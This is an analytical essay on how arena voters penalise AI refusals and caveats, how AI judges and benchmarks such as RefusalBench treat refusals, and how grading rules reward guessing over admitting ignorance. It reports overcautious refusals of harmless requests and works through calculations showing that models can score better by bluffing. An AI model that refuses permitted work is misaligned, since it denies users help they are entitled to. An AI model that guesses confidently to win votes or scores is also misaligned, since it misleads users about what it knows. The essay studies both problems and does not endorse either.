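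To check the single human labeller's work, Pasch had GPT-4-turbo sort the same 3,500 answers. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pasch then re-examined 50 of the disagreements and sided with the human label in 49, but does not mention an independent reviewer.

Because each kind of refusal makes up only about 3% of the answers, a 12% error rate could mean that misplaced normal answers outnumber the real refusals. The results limit how far this can have happened. Ethical refusals as a group won 8%, so if the real ones never won and misplaced normal answers won their usual 36%, normal answers could make up at most 0.08/0.36, or 22%, of the group. Such mistakes would also make refusals look more popular than they are, so the true penalty may be somewhat larger than the measured one.

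### Wins, losses and ties

The table shows how each type did overall and how often it won when the other answer was normal.

| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical caveat | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical caveat | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
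| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals lost about six battles for each one they won, and technical refusals lost about three. Both also tied more often than normal answers did. The data includes only wins, losses and ties, so the ties presumably include votes for "both are bad". In some of those ties, both models will have refused.

### Why caveats look harmless

Answers with ethical caveats won only 27% of their battles against normal answers. Their overall win rate was 38%, slightly higher than that of normal answers, but battles against weaker competition raised it. The overall rate therefore doesn't show that voters tolerate or like a short warning.

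A request that leads one model to add an ethical caveat is likely to draw a caveat, or sometimes a refusal, from the other. In the gambling example, an answer that supplies the formula along with a moral objection to betting will usually beat a flat refusal, but would probably lose to an answer that supplies the formula without the objection.

Suppose ethical caveats faced normal answers in two-thirds of their battles. At a 27% win rate, those battles would contribute 18 percentage points (2/3 × 27%) to the caveats' overall win rate. To reach 38%, the caveats would have to win 60% of the remaining third. Pasch's overall figures don't give the actual proportions, but this example shows how a type of answer can lose to normal answers and still match their overall win rate.

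The fair baseline is how often normal answers win against each other. In those battles, one normal answer's win is another's loss, so wins and losses are equally common. If about 31% of the battles end in ties, as they do for normal answers in general, each side wins between 34% and 35%. Against normal answers, ethical caveats therefore win about 7 percentage points less often than other normal answers do, and technical caveats about 10 points less often.

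### The penalty after adjustment

Pasch also used linear regression to estimate the penalty, in percentage points, associated with each type of answer. The regression adjusted for which model wrote the answer, what type of answer the opponent gave, the length of both answers, and how closely each matched the wording and subject of the prompt.

| Type of answer | Change in win rate | Change in loss rate |
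|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | −37.5 points | +32.0 points |
| Technical refusal | −21.4 points | +16.2 points |
| Technical caveat | −9.8 points | +10.6 points |
| Ethical caveat | −7.3 points | +11.3 points |

The figures for caveats are close to those from the simple comparison against normal answers. A drop of 37 points for ethical refusals is possible, even though normal answers win only 36% of the time, because a normal answer would have had a higher win rate in these particular battles. The opponents were probably more likely than usual to refuse or add caveats, and a normal answer does much better against such opponents. Facing an ethical refusal, for example, raises an answer's chance of winning by about 30 points. A model that refused might have won 45% of these battles by answering normally, and a drop of 37 points from there leaves 8%.

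The models that refused also seem to have been better than average. A companion paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), analyses the same battles without adjusting for which model wrote the answer, and finds a smaller penalty for ethical refusals, 32 points. That would happen if refusals came disproportionately from models that voters otherwise liked, because those models' popularity would hide part of the penalty.

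The difference between ethical and technical refusals is too large to be due to chance, but its cause can't be determined from the votes. Pasch suggests that people accept a technical refusal as a limit of the system, whereas an ethical one can feel like a judgement on them. The competing answer may also be more useful when the refusal is ethical. If one model declines to write a crude joke, the other can write it, but if one has no live gold price, the other may not have it either and can offer only an old or invented figure.

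The companion paper gives some evidence that the rater also matters. Pasch had GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs of answers. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time when GPT-4o judged, 27% when Llama did, and 8% when the visitors did. Part of the gap arises because the AI judges called fewer ties, but it is still wide with ties left out, at 38%, 32% and 14%. On technical refusals, GPT-4o was about as harsh as the visitors, with an adjusted penalty of 20 points from each.

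The lower usefulness of refusals does not fully explain why visitors penalise them, since the AI judges saw the same answers and penalised ethical refusals less than technical ones. But developers train such models to refuse some requests, and Pasch thinks this makes them favour refusals when they act as judges. The comparison therefore shows that people and these models disagree, but not whether the visitors' penalty is deserved.

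### What softens the penalty

Longer ethical refusals won more often, with a win rate 9 points higher for each additional standard deviation of length. This may be because they have room for an explanation or an alternative. Pasch counts an answer as a refusal even if it declines the request and then offers useful related help, so the extra votes may be for that help.

The 9 points are also harder to gain than they sound. Pasch seems to have measured length in standard deviations across all answers, most of which are not refusals. Refusals seem to vary much less in length, because the estimate for their own length is about five times less precise than the one for their opponents' length. If so, one standard deviation would be a very large amount of text to add to an apology. The margin of error around the 9 points runs from about 3 to 15 points.

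For technical refusals, the estimated effect of length was 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Pasch concludes that length helps only ethical refusals, but the margins of error overlap so much that the difference between the two types of refusal could be due to chance.

Refusals also did slightly better when they were closer in meaning to the prompt. Pasch measured this similarity with a language model, which gives "I can't help with that" a low score and a refusal that discusses the visitor's subject a higher one. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity went with 1.6 more points for ethical refusals and 2.5 for technical ones. Both gains are reliable but small next to the penalties of 37 and 21 points.

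Pasch then asked whether voters forgive refusals of plainly harmful requests. Pasch ran the 2,655 prompts that had led to ethical refusals through OpenAI's Moderation API, an automated filter for content such as violence and illegal activity.

| Prompt | Ethical refusals | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as harmful | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Not flagged | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% |

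The filter did not flag 70% of the prompts. These included requests for light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, so many of the refusals may have been unnecessary. But Pasch acknowledges that the filter misses some harmful prompts, so 70% is not the share of refusals that were mistakes.

Refusals of flagged prompts won more often, which Pasch takes as a sign that voters accept refusals with a clear justification. But like the raw figures for caveats, this comparison does not hold the opponent fixed. Both models are more likely to refuse a plainly harmful prompt. A refusal can then win or tie against another refusal, so refusals do better even if voters are no more forgiving. The higher share of ties on flagged prompts fits this explanation.

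The results for particular kinds of harm are even less reliable. Refusals of hateful prompts won 17% of the time, but that is only about seven wins out of 41. The paper also lists the same results for illegal requests as for violent illegal ones, and the same results for sexual requests as for violent ones, although the numbers of prompts differ. That may be a coincidence or a copying error.

### What refusing costs in rating points

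If a tie counts as half a win, a normal answer scores 0.36 + 0.31/2 = 0.515 and an ethical refusal scores 0.08 + 0.41/2 = 0.285, a penalty of 0.23 in a single battle. The effect on a model's rating is much smaller because the model refuses in only some of its battles.

Suppose a model makes an ethical refusal in 3% of its battles and gives normal answers in the rest. Its average score is

0.97 × 0.515 + 0.03 × 0.285 = 0.508

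The usual conversion from score to rating points is 400 × log10(score/(1 − score)). It gives a model that never refuses a lead of 10.4 points over the average opponent and this model a lead of 5.6, so refusing lowers its rating by about 5 points. If it refuses in 10% of its battles, its score falls to 0.492 and it trails the average opponent by 5.6 points, which is about 16 points lower than if it never refused.

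The same steps give the losses for the other types. The adjusted columns use the regression results instead of the raw ones. In those columns, the fall in score is half the fall in the win rate plus half the rise in the loss rate.

| Type of answer | Raw, in 3% of battles | Raw, in 10% | Adjusted, in 3% | Adjusted, in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | 5 points | 16 points | 7 points | 24 points |
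| Technical refusal | 3 points | 11 points | 4 points | 13 points |
| Technical caveat | 1 point | 4 points | 2 points | 7 points |
| Ethical caveat | 0 points | 0 points | 2 points | 6 points |

These conversions assume that the model is otherwise average and meets average opponents. The raw columns also assume that it would have got an average result on the prompts it refused. The regression suggests it might have done better, which is why the adjusted losses are larger.

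For comparison, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking on 28 October 2026 with a score of 1,527.5, plus or minus about 9. Gemini 4 Argon had led six days earlier with 1,517.2. A loss of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance in a single model's score, but a loss of 16 would exceed the 10.3-point gap between those two leaders. That ranking uses style control, which would offset part of the loss.

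Refusals hurt a model only if it refuses more often than its rivals. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of the answers in Pasch's data, so a model that refused in 3% of its battles was close to the average. A model that refused in 10% while its rivals refused in 3% would fall about 11 points behind them on the raw figures.

In Pasch's data, technical caveats were nearly twice as frequent as technical refusals, but the penalty for each caveat was a little over half the penalty for each refusal. On the adjusted figures, the total penalties for the two were therefore about the same.

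### Do newer votes show the same penalty?

Pasch's battles date from 2023 and 2024, and the models in them are obsolete. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used two later releases of arena votes, which include models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. A small neural network found recurring differences between the two answers in a battle, without the researchers deciding in advance what to look for. A language model then described these differences in words, and a regression measured how well each difference predicted the vote, controlling for length.

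Refusing the user's request had the largest effect of any feature found, with a win rate 31 points lower. Cautious, noncommittal wording, including disclaimers, was associated with a win rate 21 points lower. Heavy formatting raised the win rate by 19 points.

The 31 points measure something different from Pasch's 37, though the figures are close. Movva and colleagues left out ties and compared battles in which an answer refuses more than its opponent with battles in which it refuses less. A gap of 31 points therefore means the answer that refuses more gets about 34.5% of the decisive votes and its opponent gets 65.5%. In Pasch's raw data, ethical refusals won 8 battles for every 51 they lost, or 14% of the decisive votes, and technical refusals won 26%.

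The newer penalty is therefore smaller when measured the same way. The methods differ enough to explain the gap, though voters may have become more tolerant of refusals, or models may have learned to refuse more tactfully. The feature was present in 16% of battles, but a separate check found explicit refusals in only 8.8%, so the feature must also pick up answers that hold back without refusing. Holding length equal also removes the part of the penalty that comes from refusals being short. The analysis covers only English prompts, and it excludes those with objectively correct answers because, as Movva and colleagues explain, correctness may dominate the votes on them. It therefore probably includes few technical refusals of factual questions.

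The result for cautious wording matches Pasch's more closely, although the two come from different methods and different sets of votes. With a gap of 21 points, the more cautious answer gets about 39.5% of the decisive votes. Applying Pasch's adjusted penalties to the record of a normal answer gives 39% for ethical caveats and 38% for technical ones.

Movva and colleagues also tested how strongly votes against refusals affect the ranking. They took the 1,000 battles where the refusal feature was strongest, reversed the votes and recalculated the ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. The ratings of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points.

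These changes are far larger than the losses of 5 to 24 points calculated from Pasch's data, mainly because reversing a vote turns a refusal's loss into a win, which raises the score for that battle by a full point. Replacing an ethical refusal with a normal answer raises the expected score by only 0.23. The 112 points therefore show what would have happened if voters had rewarded Claude's refusals, not what Claude would have gained by answering.

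Outside arenas, raters sometimes prefer refusals. In HH-RLHF, a set of human ratings collected to train helpful and harmless models, answers that complied with violent or illegal requests had a win rate 14 points lower than refusals. The penalty on arenas reflects who votes there and what they ask for.

### Is the refusal itself the cause?

None of these vote studies is an experiment, so the penalty could partly reflect something else that comes with refusals. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, criticises Pasch's study for making no causal adjustment and shows how much such an adjustment can change the result. Kireyev studied ordinary chats instead of battles and measured whether users sent another message after a refusal.

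The method relies on randomness in how models write. The same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical prompt in another. Comparing what users do next in such conversations estimates the effect of the refusal itself, provided nothing else important differs between them.

Kireyev applied this to logs from 15 models and got precise estimates in 13 cases, some of which cover the same model with different groups of users. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by between 3 and 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The adjustment made a large difference for some models, such as Koala-13b, an early open model. Its simple gap between refused and answered prompts was 21 points, but the adjusted gap was 3 and could have been chance. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies, so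 the simple gap includes departures that the refusal didn't cause.

A battle is less exposed to this problem because the same person judges both answers to the same prompt. An impatient visitor may be quicker to press "both are bad", but impatience alone does not explain why the normal answer beats the refusal. The 4% win rate of refusals against normal answers is therefore stronger evidence than an unadjusted gap in chat logs. It still does not show how much of the loss is due to the refusal itself rather than its brevity, its tone, or the appeal of the other model's answer.

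Users can also continue a conversation without being satisfied with it. With GPT-3.5-turbo, users in one group seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. Kireyev examined their messages and found that 78% of those containing any text repeated or escalated the refused request. Those users would presumably have voted against the refusal.

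The chat logs support one of Pasch's findings about wording. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the share of users who continued fell by 16.6 points after short refusals and 9.6 after long ones. The drop after a refusal also shrank across three successive versions of GPT-4, from 17.4 points in March 2023 to 13.4 in November and 9.8 in January 2024. If voters reacted the same way, penalties measured on models from that period would overstate the penalty for a newer model, but nobody has yet applied Kireyev's method to arena votes.

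## Is the refusal penalty a fault in the votes or a fair verdict?

In Pasch's adjusted figures, voters mark ethical refusals down by about 37 percentage points. Whether that penalty is fair depends on what the model refused. If a visitor asks for a joke about lawyers, refusing benefits nobody, so a vote against the model is fair. If the visitor asks how to read the messages on a former partner's phone, refusing protects the former partner, who has no vote.

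### Whose interests a vote counts

Only the person who made the request judges a battle. Suppose an answer about the phone benefits the visitor by 1 and harms the phone's owner by 10. The vote reflects only the visitor's benefit. Collecting more votes does not help, because the other voters are judging their own requests and the phone's owner has no part in any of them. Voters could choose to consider other people, as many do in elections, but Arena asks them only which answer best fits their needs.

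Pasch notes that refusals may protect minors or meet a platform's legal duties even when they annoy users, but takes no position on how often models should refuse.

On the other hand, a refusal protects somebody only if the request was dangerous and the answer would have added to the danger. A moderation filter flagged fewer than half of the prompts that models refused in Pasch's data. If the unflagged requests were harmless, refusing them hurt only the visitor, who was well placed to judge the refusal. A refusal in a battle may also fail to keep the information from the visitor, since the other model's answer is on the same screen.

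Both arguments can be right about different battles, so we need to know how many battles of each kind there are and whether voters treat them differently. People who did not write the prompts could judge whether a full answer to each one would endanger anyone. Researchers could then compare refusals of dangerous and harmless prompts, using only battles in which the other model answered normally. The penalty should nearly vanish on dangerous prompts if voters object only to needless refusals, and should be about the same on both kinds if voters ignore other people's interests. Pasch's comparison of flagged and unflagged prompts is a step towards this test, but it did not hold the other model's answer fixed.

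### What happens when the motive is known

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote neutral questions and paired each with a harmless and a harmful motive for participants to role-play. For example, someone asking how to make fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip or planning to burn evidence. Each of 480 American participants played the asker in eight exchanges, half with harmful motives, which produced 3,840 rated pairs of questions and answers.

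The participants saw five kinds of answer, which GPT-4o had written in advance. A direct refusal gave no reason, an explained refusal gave one, and a redirection declined but offered related information. Partial compliance gave general information without usable detail and did not mention holding anything back. Full compliance answered the question.

On a seven-point scale, direct refusals scored 3.45 points lower for satisfaction than full answers, and partial compliance scored 1.41 points lower. Frustration rose by 2.85 points with direct refusals and 1.11 with partial compliance. On both measures, the negative effect of partial compliance was about 60% smaller than that of direct refusals.

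Zheng and colleagues also report that the asker's motive explained only 0.04% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the answers, while the kind of answer explained 22%. The average combines two opposite effects, so the small figure is weaker evidence than it seems that people resent a refusal even when they are playing someone who deserves one. Both effects appear when we add up the terms of the paper's regressions to get a mean rating for each combination of motive and answer.

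| Kind of answer | Satisfaction, harmless motive | Satisfaction, harmful motive | Appropriateness, harmless motive | Appropriateness, harmful motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

When people had a harmful motive, they rated full answers a little lower and outright refusals higher, finding a direct refusal about one point more appropriate. These effects nearly cancel when all the responses are averaged, so motive seems to make no difference in the average.

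Zheng and colleagues interpret the regression terms one at a time and so conclude the opposite, that refusals bother people with harmful motives more. The terms cannot be read separately in this design, because half the participants received refusals only for harmful motives and the other half only for harmless ones. The motive and the kind of answer together therefore determine which half a participant was in, so the terms overlap and only their totals have a clear meaning.

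The experiment gives some support to both sides. People objected more to refusals that were plainly needless, as we would expect if the penalty is a fair verdict. But even when they had a harmful motive, they thought it more appropriate for the model to help them (5.8) than to refuse outright (4.1).

The second result is weaker than it looks because the questions were innocuous. One was "How do vaccines work?", paired with a plan to write a misleading speech. The researchers screened the answers for harmful content, and a participant could reasonably think it absurd to refuse anyone an answer to such a question. Participants were also only pretending to have these motives, and the researchers could not check how well they kept to their roles.

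The ratings don't capture one drawback of partial compliance: the answer never says that it is incomplete, so someone with a legitimate need has no reason to look elsewhere. Participants still rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reasons, 4.41 against 4.25. Some of them probably didn't notice that anything was missing, as most readers in Park and colleagues' experiment missed the omissions. On an arena, partial compliance would probably beat a refusal but lose to a full answer, although participants rated the answers one at a time rather than choosing between them.

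### Would an AI judge be fairer?

An AI judge has no personal stake in the request, so it might seem better placed to consider other people. Zheng and colleagues tested this with five reward models, which are programs that score answers during training, and with GPT-4o as a judge. When the researchers supplied a harmful motive, most of these judges switched from favouring full answers to favouring direct or explained refusals. They were far more sensitive to the motive than the participants were. But they often ranked partial compliance, the kind of refusal participants preferred, below every other kind.

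The reward models also disagreed with one another. On a second set of questions, which looked harmful but could be harmless in context, two of them ranked full compliance first regardless of the user's motive. A judge that replaces arena voters would have only the prompt and the answers, without a note explaining why the visitor asked.

Pasch's two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, worked under those conditions. They penalized ethical refusals less than visitors did, even after adjustment for length, similarity to the prompt and the type of answer the opponent gave. The table shows the adjusted drop in win rate.

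| Type of refusal | Visitors | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 32 points | 12 points | 23 points |
| Technical | 20 points | 20 points | 29 points |

Visitors penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, where a model said it lacked the data or ability to answer. Both AI judges did the reverse. Llama penalised technical refusals more than the visitors did, so the judges were not more lenient towards refusals in general.

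The choice of judge would affect a model's ranking. Suppose an otherwise average model makes ethical refusals in 10% of its battles. It would lose about 16 rating points when visitors vote, 12 when Llama judges and 7 when GPT-4o judges, based on the raw results and counting a tie as half a win. Replacing the visitors with GPT-4o would therefore raise this model by about 9 points relative to one that never refuses, enough to reorder models with similar ratings.

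That would be a correction only if the extra credit went to justified refusals, and Pasch's results do not show whether it did. GPT-4o may have given credit for refusing dangerous requests, or for the familiar wording of a safety refusal, even in reply to a harmless joke. Splitting the AI verdicts by how dangerous the prompt was would help distinguish these explanations. Both judges are also old, and newer ones may behave differently.

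### How much models differ

If all models refused the same requests, the penalty would hardly affect the ranking. But they differ widely, at least on biology. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts in May 2026. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, counting answers that declined the task or switched to a different one.

The prompts came in sets of three, each with the same task but different targets. One set asked for a protein that binds to a common human drug target, then to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin. Weidener and colleagues call these levels benign, borderline and dual-use (knowledge that could serve both legitimate research and harm). Each model answered every prompt five times. AI judges classified the answers, and no judge rated a model from its own company.

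The table shows seven of the models. The last column subtracts the benign refusal rate from the dual-use refusal rate to measure how well a model distinguishes dual-use requests from benign ones.

| Model | Benign | Dual-use | All prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 23 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 67 points |
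| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 30 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 79 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 13 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0 points |

A model's overall refusal rate is a poor measure of its judgement. Kimi refused the most but made almost no distinction between a human protein and a toxin. Grok refused about half as often and distinguished them best. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 75% of the prompts, including every dual-use prompt, and version 4.7 refused 91%. Most of the extra refusals were of benign prompts, so the model's judgement got worse even though it looked more cautious.

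These differences affect how fair the voters' penalty is. Suppose an arena receives 1,000 prompts of this kind, 50 dangerous and 950 harmless, and each model refuses the dangerous ones at its dual-use rate in the table and the harmless ones at its benign rate. Opus 4.6 would refuse all 50 dangerous prompts and about 316 harmless ones, so 86% of its refusals would be needless. Grok would refuse about 41 dangerous prompts and 29 harmless ones, so 41% of its refusals would be needless.

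A voter who dislikes every refusal equally would therefore be right to dislike most of Opus 4.6's refusals and wrong to dislike most of Grok's. Such voters would still penalise Opus more than Grok, because it refuses five times as often. But they would penalise Llama least, because it refuses almost nothing. Their votes can be used to identify a model that refuses too much, but not to distinguish a model with good judgement from one that is willing to answer anything.

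Which prompts a model should refuse is also debatable. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, and a scientist designing a protein that binds to a toxin may be working on an antidote. Weidener and colleagues therefore added 15 prompts that plainly aimed at harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused these 96% of the time. Using them instead of the dual-use prompts raises its gap from 13 points to 92, well above any Claude model's. Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts.

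Counting refusals also misses partial answers. Gemini partly complied with 64% of the dual-use prompts, leaving out substantial parts of the answer and adding explicit caveats. Whether these answers are safer than full ones depends on what Gemini left out.

A refusal may not come from the model. Anthropic's documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes refusals that the model writes from those by automated classifiers, which can stop an answer partway. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals cited safety policy. They think this points to a small set of standard refusals rather than reasoning about each request. They interpret the high refusal rates as a property of Anthropic's whole service, including any filters.

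The refusal rate can therefore change with how people reach a model. Lipphardt et al. (2026) compared chatbots' websites with their APIs, the connections that programs use, and found stricter moderation on the websites. A standing instruction to the model can matter even more. In a smaller test by Weidener and colleagues, rewording that instruction changed the refusal rates of the two Claude models tested by less than 7 percentage points, but changed those of three models from other companies by 27 to 87 points.

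These figures don't measure how often models refuse in an arena, where few visitors ask about protein design. Several of the developers have also released newer models since May.

### Leaving refusals out of the ranking

An arena could avoid the dispute by ranking models only on battles in which neither one refused. The public log that Chen and colleagues used marks refusals, so this ranking is easy to calculate. It would show which answers people prefer when both models agree to help. It would also remove the 16-point disadvantage that the model that refuses in 10% of its battles has against an otherwise equal model that never refuses.

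But the adjustment would treat a refusal to help with break-ins the same as a refusal to write jokes. Visitors with harmless requests couldn't tell from the ranking how likely a model would be to answer them. The ranking would also exclude battles in which one model answered a harmless question well and its rival refused, so the more useful model would get no credit for its answer.

The remaining battles would not be a fair sample either. Kimi's rating on the protein-design prompts would depend on the roughly 5% it did not refuse. A model that avoids difficult subjects could gain from being judged only on easy ones. Vague answers of the kind Zheng and colleagues tested would also remain, because a filter for phrases such as "I cannot" would miss them.

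Publishing two refusal rates beside the ranking, one for harmless prompts and one for dangerous ones, would restore much of the missing information. People other than the visitors who wrote the prompts would have to decide which were dangerous. They would sometimes disagree, but their judgements would give some weight to the interests of people like the owner of the phone.

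## When does guessing beat admitting ignorance?

A model without the answer to a question can guess or respond "I don't know." Which response scores better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Most tests of AI models have no such penalty, and an arena may have none unless the voter notices the error. Some newer scoring rules, including an optional one on Arena, are meant to discourage guessing.

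### Right-or-wrong grading

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

On an exam that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, those guesses would have been the best strategy. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is about 0.003, while "I don't know" scores 0. A guess with a chance p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero.

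Models will often be in this position because some facts rarely appear in their training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the paper's theory predicts that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but a developer who wants high test scores has a reason not to.

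Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has AI judges rate answers from 1 to 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with some hallucinations, so a bluff could still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

More knowledgeable models will guess less often, but OpenAI argues in *Why language models hallucinate*, its summary of the paper, that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer a model could find. Right-or-wrong grading will still reward guesses at those questions.

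*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column of the table shows right answers minus wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
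| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

### A stated penalty for errors

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If an error costs L points and an abstention scores 0, then

expected score of a guess = p − (1 − p) × L

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining scores 0. A model with probability p of being correct gains on average by answering when p is greater than L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants models to answer only when they are more than 75% sure should set L at 3. A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, and should answer. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, and should abstain. One prompt in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025)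 sets the penalty at 100 points, which makes an answer worthwhile only above 99%.

Human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers for decades. Kalai and colleagues build on this by proposing to add penalties to the tests that developers already compete on and to tell the model the penalty, since the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about the weight a lift can carry.

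Their results show that instructions can substantially change a model's accuracy. When they told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers earned credit and that it should guess, it left just 1.5% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above the 20.2% that o4-mini scored with the same instructions. GPT-5-mini had trailed o4-mini on accuracy because it was more cautious, not because it knew less.

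They also tested whether a penalty would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, the method cut accuracy from 71% to 61% but, with a stated penalty of 1 point per error, raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.55. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern. Developers would therefore adopt the method if they looked at the penalised score instead of accuracy alone.

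One objection is that a stated penalty is useless if models don't adjust to it properly. The four models did abstain more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the double check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. Models can also be too cautious. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. It also cites evidence that telling a model to abstain can change its behaviour more than the size of the penalty does.

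The reply is that developers can train models to respond to penalties, and that a score that exposes the problem gives them a reason to try. An early attempt failed because the model behaved much the same whatever confidence target the prompt set. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a newer training method meant to make models answer or abstain according to the target. Some models also made better choices when researchers had them answer, estimate their chance of being right, and then calculate the expected score as separate steps. The failure therefore seems to come at least partly from how people train and prompt models.

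Penalties on tests, however, don't change what users like. In the Live Science essay *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, the academic Xing objects that users want confident answers to any question, so companies have a commercial reason to keep models guessing. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. Xing's objection applies directly to arenas, where the user's reaction is the score.

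### Guessing for votes

The penalty for an error in a battle depends on whether the voter notices it and how strongly they react, rather than on a rule set by an examiner. The following calculation is illustrative, because nobody has measured all of its inputs on an arena.

Let p be the chance that the model's guess is right, and d the chance that a voter catches an error. The calculation uses three scores, counting a tie as half a win:

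- 0.515 for an answer that passes, meaning that it is right or the voter misses the error. This is the score of a normal answer in Pasch's data.
- 0.355 for a technical refusal, also from Pasch's data.
- 0.20 for an error the voter catches. This figure is an assumption.

The chance of a caught error is (1 − p) × d, and each one lowers the score by 0.315, so

expected score of a guess = 0.515 − 0.315 × (1 − p) × d

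Guessing beats refusing when (1 − p) × d is below 0.16/0.315, or about 0.51. Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer (p = 0.3) and voters catch 40% of errors (d = 0.4). The chance of a caught error is 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28, and the guess has an expected score of 0.43. Because 0.28 is below 0.51, the model should guess even though it will probably be wrong.

If voters catch half of all errors, (1 − p) × d cannot exceed 0.5, so guessing always scores better on average than refusing. When the model is certain to be wrong, the margin is tiny, with a wrong answer averaging 0.358 and a refusal 0.355. This creates almost the same incentive as a right-or-wrong exam. If voters catch fewer errors, a wrong answer clearly scores better than a refusal, which is a worse incentive than the exam's. If they catch every error, guessing scores better only when p exceeds about 0.49, much as it would on an exam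 that deducts 1 point for a wrong answer.

This result depends on the assumed score of 0.20 for a caught error. If a caught error always lost the battle and scored 0, and voters caught half of all errors, a model would need to be at least 38% sure of its answer for guessing to beat admitting ignorance. If a caught error scored 0.285, the same as an ethical refusal, guessing would be better however unsure the model was, unless voters caught more than 70% of errors.

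The value of d surely varies by question. Readers in Park and colleagues' experiment caught contradictions far more often than omissions, and crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most of the errors in assertive answers. Both groups were told to look for errors. Arena voters are not, so they may catch fewer, although a correct answer from the other model can alert them to a mistake.

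The refusal score is also an approximation, because it comes from answers that declined a whole task, sometimes because no model could have done it. An answer that leaves out only one date would probably score better than 0.355, so the penalty for abstaining on that date would be smaller.

A model can also guess while admitting doubt. Technical caveats scored 0.455 in Pasch's data, well above technical refusals. If a hedged guess always got that score, and voters caught half of all errors, a confident guess would beat it only when the model was more than 62% sure. This probably overstates the value of hedging, because voters can catch hedged errors too, and hedged answers to hard questions will contain more errors than the average answer with a caveat. Still, an unsure model may score better by hedging than by guessing confidently, even when a refusal would score worse than both.

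### Arena's composite rule

Arena's factuality ranking adds a penalty that does not depend on the voter. It finds the ratings that minimise a combined loss. A loss measures how badly the ratings predict the results. In simplified form,

combined loss = (1 − w) × loss on votes + w × loss on fact-checks

Both losses use the Bradley-Terry model, and Arena adds a small term that keeps the ratings from becoming extreme. The weight w is 25% by default. Arena chose this figure to keep inaccurate models from the top of the ranking while leaving most of the decision to voters.

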